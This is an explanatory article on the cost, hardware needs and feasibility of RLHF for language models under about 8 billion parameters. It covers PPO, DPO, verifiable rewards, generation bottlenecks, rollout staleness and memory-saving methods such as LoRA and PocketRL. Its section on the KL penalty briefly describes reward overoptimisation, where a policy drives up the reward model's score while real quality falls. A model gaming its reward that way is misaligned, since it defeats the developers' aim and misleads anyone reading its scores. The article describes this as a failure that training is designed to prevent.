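# Cost and feasibility of reinforcement learning from human feedback for small language models

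## What is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and what counts as a small model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model to give responses that people prefer. A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which one they would pick, and the language model then learns to give responses that the second model scores highly. The method suits tasks where a good result is hard to specify but easy to recognise, such as writing a tactful reply or a clear summary.

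RLHF became famous through ChatGPT and remains a standard part of training large commercial models. It is less clear whether it makes sense for a model small enough to run on a phone. The full procedure keeps several models in memory, requires human judgements and takes more engineering than ordinary fine-tuning, and a small model may have little capacity to benefit from it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback was used for games before it was used for chatbots. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents to play Atari games by showing people two short clips of play and asking which looked better. The agents could reach a competitive level without access to the game score. OpenAI then applied the method to text, and in 2022 it published InstructGPT, whose recipe is the starting point for most later work.

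### One prompt through the pipeline

Pretraining on web text produces a "base" model, which continues whatever text it is given. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from the base version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model supplied the right name and then continued with gambling legislation and calendar trivia. Tülu 3, a model of the same size after RLHF and related training, answered in two sentences.

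Four stages separate the two kinds of model. In an example of Lambert's, a user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking.

1. **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT).** The developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the base model to reproduce those responses token by token. Afterwards the model answers the panicking user instead of continuing the message. But each prompt in the data came with a single response, so the model has had no examples of a better answer beside a worse one.
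2. **Collecting preference pairs.** The SFT model writes two responses to the same prompt. One is blunt: practise, get some sleep, stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress and suggests a single run-through and one or two points to get across. An annotator marks the warmer one as better. The prompt, the two responses and the label make up one preference pair.
3. **Training the reward model.** The developer takes a copy of the SFT model, swaps its final layer for one that outputs a single number, and trains it on the pairs until preferred responses tend to score higher. For the two responses above it might return 1.8 and 0.8.
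4. **Reinforcement learning.** The prompt goes back to the language model, which at this stage goes by the name of the policy. The policy generates new responses, known as rollouts, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more likely and those of low-scoring responses less likely. The updated policy generates the next batch, and so on for many rounds. No annotator takes part.

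Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also gives the amount of data used at each stage of training. InstructGPT used on the order of 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Recipes have since come to use more data. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million SFT examples and about a million preference pairs.

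### The objective

Reinforcement learning in stage four maximises this quantity:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

For each prompt $x$ drawn from the training prompts $D$, the policy $\pi$ generates a response $y$, and the reward model assigns it a score $r(x,y)$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many such draws. The formula then subtracts $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. This subtracted term is called the KL penalty.

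To estimate the divergence, the training program runs each sampled response through both models, adds up the log-probabilities each model assigns to the response's tokens, and subtracts the reference model's total from the policy's. If the policy gives a response twice the probability that the reference model does, the difference is ln 2, or about 0.69. *Lecture 10* of Lambert's course on post-training reports a $\beta$ of 0.05 for the open-source library Open Instruct. At that setting, the deduction is about 0.035 of a reward point.

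The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement. It has learned from a limited set of pairs, and its scores become unreliable for text unlike anything in them. How much freedom $\beta$ allows can be read off the policy that would maximise the objective exactly:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Imagine that the two replies to the panicking user were the only possible ones, and that the reference model gives the warm reply 20% of the time. The reward gap between them is 1. With $\beta$ at 10, the ideal policy gives the warm reply about 22% of the time, so the developer has paid for a training run and got the SFT model back. At $\beta$ = 1 the share rises to 40%. At $\beta$ = 0.1 it passes 99.9%, and the policy has all but abandoned the alternative on the word of an imperfect scorer. (The same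 $\beta$ can be strict or lax depending on the scale of the rewards, which is one reason settings copied from another project may fail.)

When $\beta$ is too small, the usual result is overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the real quality of the responses falls. The Manning edition of Lambert's book lists symptoms including repeated text, sudden switches of language and strings of special characters. Early RLHF on language models adjusted $\beta$ automatically during the run, raising it whenever the divergence exceeded a target. The current practice is to use a small fixed value.

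### Where the responses come from, and how many weights to train

Stage four is on-policy, meaning the current version of the model generates the data that trains it. This keeps the feedback aimed at mistakes the model makes, but the model has to generate fresh text throughout the run. Offline training uses a fixed set of responses, which other models may have written. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known offline method, adjusts the policy directly on preference pairs, with no reward model and no rollouts. Offline training is much simpler to run, but some of its pairs may compare two responses that the model being trained would never have written.

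Writers use these terms loosely. Lambert notes that work on preference training often calls responses "on-policy" if the SFT model generated them just before preference training began. A developer generates such data once and can reuse it, so its cost is closer to that of offline training.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) mainly reduces the memory needed for training. The developer freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices. For example, a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA adapter of rank 16 adds one matrix of 4,096 by 16 and another of 16 by 4,096, which together hold about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. This saves memory because the optimiser, the routine that updates the weights, stores extra values for every weight being trained. LoRA does little to reduce the time that rollouts take, since the whole model still has to generate them.

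### Reward models and verifiable rewards

RLHF needs a reward model when no answer key can settle how good a response is. An explanation of opportunity cost, for example, has to be judged on whether it is clear, accurate and complete. If the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, a few lines of code can extract the final number, compare it with 77 and return 1 or 0. Unit tests do the same for programming tasks. This kind of reward is called a verifiable reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), the paper behind the Tülu 3 model, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a method that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a checking function.

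Most recent figures for the cost of reinforcement learning on small models come from work with verifiable rewards, because a research group with one graphics processor (GPU) and no budget for annotators can start from a public set of maths problems with known answers. In *Lecture 5*, Lambert credits the method's rise to unambiguous rewards, mature software and base models that had become good enough by about 2024. Large developers have also moved towards this method. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) puts reinforcement learning at about 5% of pretraining GPU-hours for DeepSeek R1, from January 2025, and at more than 1.7 times pretraining GPU-hours for Beam, a model of 501 billion parameters from October 2026.

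These figures need some adjustment before they are useful for RLHF. The cost of generating rollouts still applies, as does the memory for the policy's weights and the optimiser, but the figures exclude preference labels and the reward model. Anyone running RLHF has to pay for the labels beforehand, train the reward model, and then keep it available to score every rollout.

Many verifiable-reward recipes also set $\beta$ to zero, since a program that checks answers is much harder to exploit than a reward model. Without a KL penalty they don't need a reference model, so their memory figures may leave out the frozen copy of the policy that RLHF would normally use. However, training on maths and code often produces thousands of tokens of reasoning per answer, while a chat reply may end after a few hundred. A GPU-hour figure from a maths run can therefore overstate the compute RLHF needs for generation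 while understating nearly everything else. Lambert points out that the two methods are less distinct in practice than on paper, because many current runs mix both kinds of reward.

### What counts as small

There is no agreed size below which a language model counts as small. *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026) cites published upper limits of roughly 5 to 10 billion parameters, as well as definitions based on whether a model runs acceptably on consumer hardware. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building a small model into a mobile game, puts the usual limit at 3 billion parameters. A survey cited in *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026) covers models with 100 million to 5 billion parameters.

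A ceiling of about 8 billion parameters is on the generous side, but it includes the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on which open research groups develop their methods. The Tülu 3 team, for example, ran on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations at the 7-billion scale before settling on its recipe. Models below the ceiling vary too much in size to treat as one group, so three bands are more useful.

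| Parameters | Examples | Weights at 4 bits each | Typical hardware for running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 billion | SmolLM2-360M | Under 0.25 GB | An ordinary processor, with no GPU |
| 0.5 to 3 billion | Qwen3-0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.25 to 1.5 GB | A phone |
| 3 to 8 billion | Phi-4 Mini (3.8B), OLMo 2 7B | 1.5 to 4 GB | A laptop or one consumer GPU |

The memory column covers only the weights and assumes 4-bit quantisation, which stores each weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. *On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* (2026) cites work that identifies this as the main reason language models are practical on devices with 4 to 8 GB of memory. These figures are for running a finished model. Training one takes several times as much memory, so a model that runs on a phone still needs a proper GPU for training.

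Generation speed falls quickly as models get larger. *On-Device Language Models for Privacy-Preserving Stress Prediction* (2026) measured three models under mobile workloads. Qwen3-0.6B generated about 78 to 83 tokens per second, Qwen3-1.7B about 51 to 57, and Granite 3.3, with 2 billion parameters, 32 to 36. An ordinary desktop processor is fast enough for very short outputs. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) estimates that SmolLM2-360M would take about 120 milliseconds on one to identify a relation between two things in a passage, which takes around five tokens of output.

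People accept the limits of small models for practical reasons, including privacy. *On-device System of Compositional Multi-tasking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model on the user's own device can read private messages without sending them to a server, though *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* cautions that logs, telemetry and poor disk security can still leak them. Local models also work offline and respond without a network delay, and the provider saves the cost of serving each request. Google's Chrome browser already uses Gemini Nano to summarise text locally, and Apple Intelligence also includes on-device models (*As We May Search*, 2026).

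The reason to train small models further is the way they fail. According to *Less Is More*, a small model that has to return data in a fixed format may add stray formatting, translate the field names into another language, stop halfway, or return well-formed data with the wrong contents. Some of these faults have more to do with how the model responds than with what it knows, and RLHF is best at changing how a model responds. But a program can check for several of them, so training with a verifiable reward, or plain SFT, is a serious alternative.

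### Three tests of feasibility

Whether RLHF is feasible on a given model depends on three separate tests, and a project can pass any two and fail the third.

The cost of reinforcement learning from human feedback includes GPU-hours, labels and staff time, and the price of one successful run is a poor guide to the total. Lambert estimates that developing a post-training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the final few runs. A developer can avoid much of that by copying a published recipe for the same model, but probably not if their model or task is unusual.

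A developer can get reinforcement learning from human feedback to run only if the models fit in memory together, the software supports them, and training stays stable long enough to finish. Memory is seldom the obstacle for the smallest models, but at 7 or 8 billion parameters it may rule out training before the other requirements matter.

To show that RLHF improved a model, an evaluation should compare it with the SFT model, and with what cheaper training could have made of that model, on prompts like those it will receive in use. A higher reward-model score is weak evidence of improvement, because the policy was trained to raise that score. Chat benchmarks can also mislead. Lambert recalls a run of papers from 2023 and 2024 in which preference-trained models of around 7 billion parameters appeared to beat GPT-4 on automatic chat rankings, but few people used the models because they did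 not perform as well in general use. Alibaba's Qwen team reported that DPO raised its models' results in human preference evaluations but lowered them on benchmarks.

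## Why does generating responses take so much of the training time?

A language model can train on a finished response all at once, but it has to generate that response one token at a time. This makes generation the slowest part of most reinforcement learning runs, even though training needs about three times as much arithmetic per token. The gap depends mostly on response length and the software used for generation. With short responses and good software, training can take longer than generation.

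### Reading the weights for every token

To produce one token, a GPU multiplies numbers that represent the text by the weights in every layer of the model. To use these weights, the GPU has to copy them from its main memory into a small, fast memory next to its arithmetic units. Even a small model's weights take up gigabytes and the fast memory holds megabytes, so the GPU can't keep them there and has to read them all again for each new token.

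The GPU also has to read the attention cache. Attention is the operation through which earlier tokens influence the next one. For every token so far, the cache holds two lists of numbers per layer, a key and a value, so that the GPU doesn't have to compute them again. The cache grows with each token, and the GPU reads all of it to produce the next one.

When the model trains on a response, the whole response already exists, so the GPU can process all its tokens in parallel. The GPU then reads the weights once for thousands of tokens, and arithmetic limits the speed.

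An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, can read about 3.35 terabytes per second from its main memory and perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. It can therefore do roughly 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. When generating a single response, it does one multiplication and one addition each time it reads a two-byte weight, or one operation per byte, so more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity goes unused.

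The usual solution is batching, in which the GPU generates many responses at once and uses each read of the weights for all of them. A batch of 128 responses raises the work done to 128 operations per byte read, which is still less than half of what the GPU could do.

### A worked example

As an example, a model with 1.5 billion parameters generates 128 rollouts of 1,000 tokens each on one H100, then trains on them. We assume the weights take 2 bytes each (3 GB in all), the rollouts fit in one batch and finish together, memory runs at its full rated speed, and training reaches 40% of the rated arithmetic speed. We leave out the prompts.

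- **Weight reads:** 3 GB at 3.35 terabytes per second takes 0.9 milliseconds. The GPU does this 1,000 times, once for each position in the responses, so the reads take about 0.9 seconds.
- **Training arithmetic:** training takes about six operations per parameter per token. For 128,000 tokens, that is 1.15 × 10¹⁵ operations, or about 2.9 seconds.

The Estimate that generation takes only a quarter of the time leaves out reading the attention cache. *Optimzing our LLM RL Pipeline*, a researcher's account of speeding up reinforcement learning on Qwen3-1.7B, gives the dimensions of a model of nearly the same size: 28 layers, each storing 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers per token. At 2 bytes per number, that is about 115 kilobytes per token. By the end of the batch, the cache holds 14.7 GB, five times as much as the weights. Its average size over the run is half that, and reading it 1,000 times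 takes about 2.2 seconds. Including these reads brings the estimate for generation to 3.1 seconds, slightly longer than training.

Generation takes a much larger share of the time when responses are longer. Total cache reading grows with the square of the length, since there are more tokens to produce and more cache to read for each of them. At 16,000 tokens per response, the cache reads take about 560 seconds and the training arithmetic, including attention, takes about 75, so generation would take close to 90% of the time. The full cache would also take up 235 GB, far more than one H100 can hold, so the GPU would have to generate the rollouts in smaller batches and read the weights again for each batch.

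### Why real runs are slower still

Hardware rarely reaches its rated speed during generation. In *Mind the Memory Gap*, Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2025) measured OPT-2.7B, an older 2.7-billion-parameter model, on an H100. It processed 225 tokens per second, counting both prompt and generated tokens, when handling one response at a time, and 7,607 when handling 256 at a time. Speed therefore rose only 34 times for a batch 256 times larger. At the higher rate, the 128,000 tokens in the worked example would take 17 seconds. The comparison is rough because OPT-2.7B is larger than the model in the example and its attention design needs a bigger cache, but it shows how far the ideal figure can be from practice.

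Recasens and colleagues found that memory still limits generation speed when batches are large. Many engineers had assumed that large batches stop helping because the GPU runs out of arithmetic capacity. Responses in a batch share the model's weights, but each has its own cache, so the amount of cache data the GPU must read grows with the batch. In all the models they tested, the GPU spent over half of its cycles during attention waiting for data.

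Small batches also waste time. In the OPT-2.7B tests, the total time hardly changed until the batch passed 32 responses, so generating four responses took about as long as generating 32. In RLHF, the reward model, the reference model and the optimiser may all take up GPU memory that the cache could use, leaving room for fewer responses in each batch.

Generation also takes longer because of stragglers, the few responses that run much longer than the rest. Training can't begin until the last one finishes, unless the system lets generation and training overlap. In *History Rhymes*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) monitored 64 GPUs during a maths training run with a 32-billion-parameter model. The first GPU to finish its share of the responses sat idle for about 76% of the generation stage.

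Software overhead can take more time than any of these. In *Optimzing our LLM RL Pipeline*, the first version of the program split the weights across 16 of Google's TPU chips and collected them again for every token. It also stored the cache at twice the necessary precision and kept two copies of it. Fixing these faults raised the rate from about 3.4 to 59 responses per second with the same chips, model and response length.

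### How much of the time goes on generation

The most relevant measurements for RLHF come from *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced an open-source training library. When Hu, Wu and colleagues profiled PPO on Llama 2 7B, generation took 80% of the training time. They also timed each stage of training with their library and with DeepSpeed-Chat, an earlier one.

Generating responses takes the largest share of training time when models produce long reasoning. He et al. trained 32-billion-parameter models on maths and code with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

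| Run | Reward | Share of time spent generating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, initial profile (Hu and colleagues) | Reward model | 80% |
| Llama 2 7B with DeepSpeed-Chat (Hu and colleagues) | Reward model | 69% |
| Llama 2 7B with OpenRLHF (Hu and colleagues) | Reward model | 56% |
| 32B model, code, up to 16,000 tokens (He and colleagues) | Verifiable | 84% |
| 32B model, maths, up to 16,000 tokens (He and colleagues) | Verifiable | 91% |
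| 32B models, up to 32,000 tokens or more (He and colleagues) | Verifiable | Over 95% |

Better software improved generation more than the difference between 69% and 56% suggests. Both runs had 16 GPUs. DeepSpeed-Chat used all of them to generate responses and took 590 seconds, while OpenRLHF used four and took 263 seconds, which is about a ninth of the GPU time for the same 1,024 prompts.

The figures for maths and code are a poor guide to RLHF on a small chat model, because chat replies are much shorter. In one of the maths runs, the average response grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens over 320 training steps. Chat replies can also get longer during RLHF, but rarely by that much.

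In *Asynchronous RLHF* (2024), Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues provide the closest evidence for short responses. They used a reward model to train models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. At 2.8 billion, training on three GPUs took twice as long as generating on one, so training used six times as much GPU time and generation accounted for only about a seventh of the total. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot whose replies averaged about 290 tokens, with one GPU generating and seven training. Running the two jobs at once instead of in turn cut the total time by 38%, so generation on one of the eight GPUs took at most 62% of the original time.

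With a fast generation engine, generating replies of a few hundred tokens takes perhaps half of the elapsed training time, and often a much smaller share of the GPU time. With ordinary training software, generation can easily take up most of the training time, even for short replies.

### Making generation cheaper

The easiest improvement is to generate responses with software built for that purpose. vLLM, the engine that OpenRLHF uses, starts a new response whenever one in the batch finishes, and stores the cache in small blocks so that more responses fit in memory. Noukhovitch and colleagues found it 12 times faster than Hugging Face's transformers library at generating 128-token responses with a 7-billion-parameter model. However, the system needs a second copy of the policy, which it has to update after each training step. Two programs that run the same model may also assign slightly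 different probabilities to the same token, and the reinforcement learning algorithm depends on those probabilities.

When an algorithm generates several responses to each prompt, the GPU can process the prompt once and reuse the cached result for every response. *RLHFless* (Wei, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that repeating this work took about 22% of GPU time when a 3-billion-parameter model generated four responses to each maths problem. Reusing the cache does not affect the responses, but either they all have to be generated on the same GPU, which limits how many can run in parallel, or the system has to send the cache from one GPU to another. Chat prompts with long instructions and short replies should benefit more than maths problems with long solutions.

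*History Rhymes* describes RhymeRL, a system that saves time by reusing parts of earlier responses. Training runs on maths often go through the same problems 50 to 100 times, and He and colleagues found that 75% to 95% of the tokens in a response could be reused from the previous attempt. RhymeRL proposes a stretch of the old response, and the model checks all of its tokens in one pass and keeps those it accepts. This does not change the model's output probabilities. Together with better scheduling, it made training up to 2.6 times faster. A chat run that uses each prompt once would gain little, because it has no old responses to reuse.

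Another approach is to overlap the stages. *OPPO* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this in two ways for PPO with a reward model. First, the system sends each response to the reward model in chunks, so that the reward model can process the beginning while the policy is still generating the rest. This doesn't change the score, so quality is unaffected, though chunks that are too small slow both models down. Second, the system starts a few more responses than it needs, trains on the first ones to finish and carries the unfinished ones over to the next step. This slightly reduces accuracy, because the carried-over responses begin under one version of the policy and end under another.

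On questions from Stack Exchange, a 7-billion-parameter model reached its final reward in 2,300 minutes with OPPO, compared with 4,300 with TRL, a widely used library that is not especially fast. A 3-billion-parameter model took 5,200 minutes instead of 13,000. Carrying over the stragglers contributed more to these gains than sending chunks. OPPO's advantage was smaller against two faster systems on the same hardware. It took about 100 seconds per step, compared with 110 for AReaL and 125 for the basic configuration of verl. A developer who already uses a fast library should expect the smaller gain.

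RLHFless changes how many GPUs are in use at each moment without changing the training procedure. It is built for "serverless" computing, in which a customer pays for capacity only while using it. The system predicts the length of each response from the model's last response to the same prompt, puts prompts with similar predictions on the same GPUs, and releases those GPUs as soon as they finish. In tests on models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, with responses capped at 2,048 tokens, Wei and colleagues report up to 44.8% lower cost and up to 1.35 times the speed.

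The 44.8% saving is the best result, and it is measured in GPU-seconds, so the saving in money will be smaller if the provider charges more for on-demand capacity. The tasks were maths, science questions and code, despite the system's name. A team that owns its GPUs would save only if it had other work for the ones it released. The method also relies on repeated prompts, although reference answers can provide a first estimate of response length.

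### Training on slightly stale rollouts

In synchronous training, the policy generates a batch of rollouts, trains on it and only then generates the next. If generation and training run on separate GPUs, one set is always idle. Asynchronous training runs both at once, which can at most halve the elapsed time, and only when the two take equally long. However, the rollouts then come from an older version of the policy. Their staleness is the number of times the policy has been updated since that version.

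Algorithms such as PPO and GRPO compensate for staleness by weighting each token according to how much more or less likely the current policy is to produce it than the older policy that generated it. As the two policies diverge, some of these weights become very large. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) found that a handful of responses then dominate each update, which makes training erratic.

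Researchers disagree about how much staleness is safe. Yan and colleagues report that a staleness of five updates slowed learning and lowered the quality of the final model, and they use this to argue against asynchronous training. Yet their own method, OPPO, delays about 21% of responses, almost all by exactly one step, and the resulting models scored about the same on standard benchmarks as models trained without delay.

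Noukhovitch and colleagues also found that their summarisation models reached the same quality with one-step-old rollouts as with fresh ones at all three sizes. Their 8-billion-parameter chatbot beat human-written answers 57.2% of the time, according to GPT-4o, whether it was trained on fresh or one-step-old rollouts. They used online DPO, in which the policy writes two responses, the reward model picks the better one, and the policy trains on the pair. Quality fell when the rollouts were older, and it fell more with PPO than with online DPO.

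So the two papers mostly agree that a staleness of one step is safe, but that five steps may not be. The evidence from maths training is more mixed. According to *GAC* (2026), ordinary GRPO loses a good deal of accuracy at a staleness of 16 and collapses at 32. With a correction to the updates, however, an 8-billion-parameter model trained at a staleness of 16 scores within 0.1 points of one trained synchronously. Huang and colleagues kept training stable at a staleness of 128 with their own correction.

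Part of the explanation is that counting updates ignores their size. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained Llama 3.2 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on maths with a verifiable reward. They varied the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and the number of updates between refreshes of the policy that generates the rollouts. Stability depended on the product of the two, and doubling the interval roughly halved the highest stable learning rate. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, for example, both models were stable with a refresh every 16 updates and collapsed with one every 32. Reducing the rate to 8 × 10⁻⁸ kept the 3-billion-parameter model stable for about 1,400 updates with a refresh every 32.

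A short trial may not reveal instability. The unstable run at 10⁻⁷ collapsed only after 320 updates, and some unstable runs improved at first. Song and colleagues recommend testing the interval and the learning rate together for the full length of the planned run. They did not test reward models, so their exact thresholds may not carry over to RLHF.

Small models also tolerate old rollouts less well. When Noukhovitch and colleagues trained policies on increasingly old rollouts, the 410-million-parameter model fell well short of its best result at 16 and 32 updates per batch, while the 2.8-billion-parameter model stayed close to its best even at 64. Making the reward model larger did not help. For a policy of a few hundred million parameters, there is little reason to go beyond one step, especially if the replies are so short that the GPUs already spend most of their time on training.

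## How much hardware does a run need, and what does it cost?

The hardware a run needs depends mainly on how much GPU memory its models take up. Classical RLHF with PPO uses four models at once, and at 7 billion parameters each they need at least 252 GB, more than three H100s can hold. Newer methods need much less. In November 2026, a complete reinforcement learning run on a 7-billion-parameter model cost $4.71 on one consumer GPU, though it used a verifiable reward rather than a learned one. Among the runs priced below, the only complete one with learned rewards at that size comes to about $440. These figures are for single runs, and a project usually takes many.

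### The four models of PPO

PPO trains the policy and the critic, while the reward model and the reference model stay frozen. At each token, the critic predicts the response's final reward. PPO compares this prediction with the actual score to work out whether the response did better or worse than expected.

A frozen model needs only its weights, at 2 bytes per parameter. A model in training needs 16 bytes per parameter, by a count that comes from *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on reducing training memory, and that *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses:

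- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight that the GPU computes with;
- 2 bytes for the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weight;
- 4 bytes for a 32-bit "master" copy of the weight, precise enough to record very small changes;
- 8 bytes for two running averages that Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps for each weight.

If all four models are the same size, the total is

$$\underbrace{16}_{\text{policy}} + \underbrace{16}_{\text{critic}} + \underbrace{2}_{\text{reference}} + \underbrace{2}_{\text{reward}} = 36 \text{ bytes per parameter.}$$

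That makes 13 GB for a model with 360 million parameters, 54 GB at 1.5 billion and 252 GB at 7 billion.

The generation engine's copy of the policy takes another 2 bytes per parameter, and the attention cache for 128 rollouts of 1,000 tokens took 14.7 GB in the earlier example. With both included, PPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model takes about 72 GB of memory, so it only just fits on an 80 GB H100.

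The remaining 8 GB must hold the activations, the intermediate results the GPU keeps until it computes the gradients. These grow with the length of the text. Cui and Cheng, in *MetroRLHF*, trained Qwen3-0.6B with LoRA on sequences of 32,000 tokens and measured a peak of 72.3 GiB, although the weights take up only about 1 GiB. (A GiB is about 7% more than a GB.) Their method processes each sequence in blocks, from end to beginning, and reuses the attention cache left over from generation. Blocks of 1,000 tokens cut the peak to 12.2 GiB but nearly doubled the training time. With blocks of 4,000 tokens, the peak was 19.5 GiB and training took only 14% longer. Qwen3-8B, which did not fit on a 192 GB GPU without this method, needed 57.5 GiB.

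Chat training would gain much less from this, because a 1,000-token exchange would need only about 2 GiB of activations on the 0.6-billion-parameter model, assuming activation memory grows in proportion to length.

### How each saving changes the sum

The table applies the same count to set-ups that need less memory. It leaves out activations, caches and the LoRA adapters. At rank 16, the adapters add about 1 GB for each 7-billion-parameter model in training.

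| Set-up | Bytes per parameter | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, training all weights | 36 | 54 GB | 252 GB |
| No critic, training all weights | 20 | 30 GB | 140 GB |
| PPO with LoRA, four separate models | 8 | 12 GB | 56 GB |
| PPO with LoRA, adapters switched off to recover the frozen models | 4 | 6 GB | 28 GB |
| PPO with LoRA, one shared base model | 2 | 3 GB | 14 GB |
| No critic, LoRA, separate reward model | 4 | 6 GB | 28 GB |
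| The same with 4-bit weights | 1 | 1.5 GB | 7 GB |

GRPO doesn't need a critic because it compares each rollout with its group's average score. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, says this saves close to half the run's memory. That is right for a run with a verifiable reward and no reference model, where memory falls from 32 bytes per parameter to 16. With a reward model and a reference model, it falls by 44%. Using a smaller critic saves some of this memory. *SPPO* (2026) pairs a 1.5-billion-parameter critic with a 7-billion-parameter policy, which would reduce the 252 GB to 164 GB.

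**LoRA and shared models.** LoRA shrinks the gradients and optimiser state, and it can also remove the need to load separate frozen models. A policy with its adapter switched off is identical to the reference model. The critic starts as a copy of the reward model, so *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) recovers the reward model by switching off the critic's adapter. The paper's method, Hydra-PPO, also merges the policy and critic into one base model with two output layers, one for the next token and one for the score, while keeping separate adapters for the policy and the critic.

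They measured memory and speed with Llama 7B on questions from Stack Exchange, using a learned reward:

| Method | Batch size per GPU | Model memory | Activations | Total | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, training all weights (estimate) | 1 | 111.8 GB | 101.3 GB | 220 GB | – |
| PPO with LoRA | 1 | 53.2 GB | 12.5 GB | 68.0 GB | 18.75 |
| Hydra-PPO | 4 | 15.9 GB | 52.8 GB | 71.1 GB | 6.47 |
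| Hydra-PPO with a single adapter | 4 | 14.3 GB | 51.4 GB | 67.9 GB | 5.01 |

These figures are per GPU, on eight A100s. The first row is an estimate scaled up from a 1.3-billion-parameter model, because full PPO did not fit in memory. Its model memory is well below 252 GB because the eight GPUs split the optimiser state. The two LoRA rows with separate adapters are close to the 56 GB and 14 GB in the count.

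Hydra-PPO used slightly more memory in total than ordinary LoRA because Santacroce and colleagues put the memory they had saved toward a larger batch, which made generation much faster. At 7 billion parameters, Hydra-PPO had an average win rate of 55.5% against the other methods in comparisons judged by GPT-4, compared with 50.7% for ordinary LoRA and 48.6% for the SFT model. With OPT-1.3B, ordinary LoRA did better, at 56.6% to Hydra-PPO's 52.3%. Santacroce and colleagues suspect that the smaller model had too little capacity to do both jobs. The single-adapter version was unstable, and at 7 billion parameters it did worse than the SFT model.

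At 1.5 billion parameters, merging the models saves only a few gigabytes and may make the result worse. Switching off the adapter to recover the reference model doesn't have this drawback, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends it.

Quantising the frozen weights to 4 bits cuts their memory to a quarter. The rounding slightly changes the model's outputs, so a quantised reward model may reverse the ranking of two responses with similar scores.

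Memory savings tend to be smaller than expected from the count, because activations and caches don't shrink with the models. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), a single frozen model served as both reward model and critic in PPO. By the count, this should save 44% of memory, but measured peak memory fell by 27%. Each training step took 19% less time.

### PocketRL

Gradient compression saves memory by shrinking the gradient and the optimiser state, but unlike LoRA, it trains all the original weights. *LoGRA* (2026) does this by projecting the gradient onto random directions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way on maths problems with a verifiable reward reached a peak accuracy of 72.3%, compared with 72.5% for ordinary training.

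*PocketRL* (Chung and Du, 2026) compresses the gradient in a way that keeps more of it. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full gradient has 16.8 million numbers. PocketRL picks 128 directions in the input space and records the gradient only along those, which takes about 524,000 numbers. The optimiser works on the compressed gradient, and the program then expands the resulting update to the full size of the layer.

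The choice of directions matters a great deal. The gradient of a layer is

$$G = \sum_t g_t\, x_t^{\top}$$

where $x_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$ and $g_t$ measures how the error changes with the layer's output. Every row of $G$ is therefore a weighted sum of the inputs. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 128 directions are enough to capture 68% of the inputs' squared size, so the gradient is likely to lie largely along those directions too. PocketRL finds them by mixing a sample of the inputs at random and extracting a set of perpendicular directions from the mixtures. It repeats this every eight updates.

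Directions fitted this way retained 45.5% of the squared gradient, while random ones retained 7.3%. When Chung and Du used random directions in PocketRL and changed nothing else, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 68.2% to 55.4%.

PocketRL also saves memory by not keeping a 32-bit master copy of the weights. In the 16-bit format BF16, neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, but reinforcement learning often changes a weight by only about 0.000001 at a time. Adding such a change to a 16-bit weight and rounding the result gives the old weight back, however many times the step is repeated. PocketRL therefore stores the remainder lost to rounding in 4 extra bits, in sixteenths of the gap between neighbouring values, and includes it in the next update. It rounds changes smaller than a sixteenth of the gap up or down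 at random, with odds that make the total right on average. Without the stored remainder, accuracy fell from 69.1% to 60.9%.

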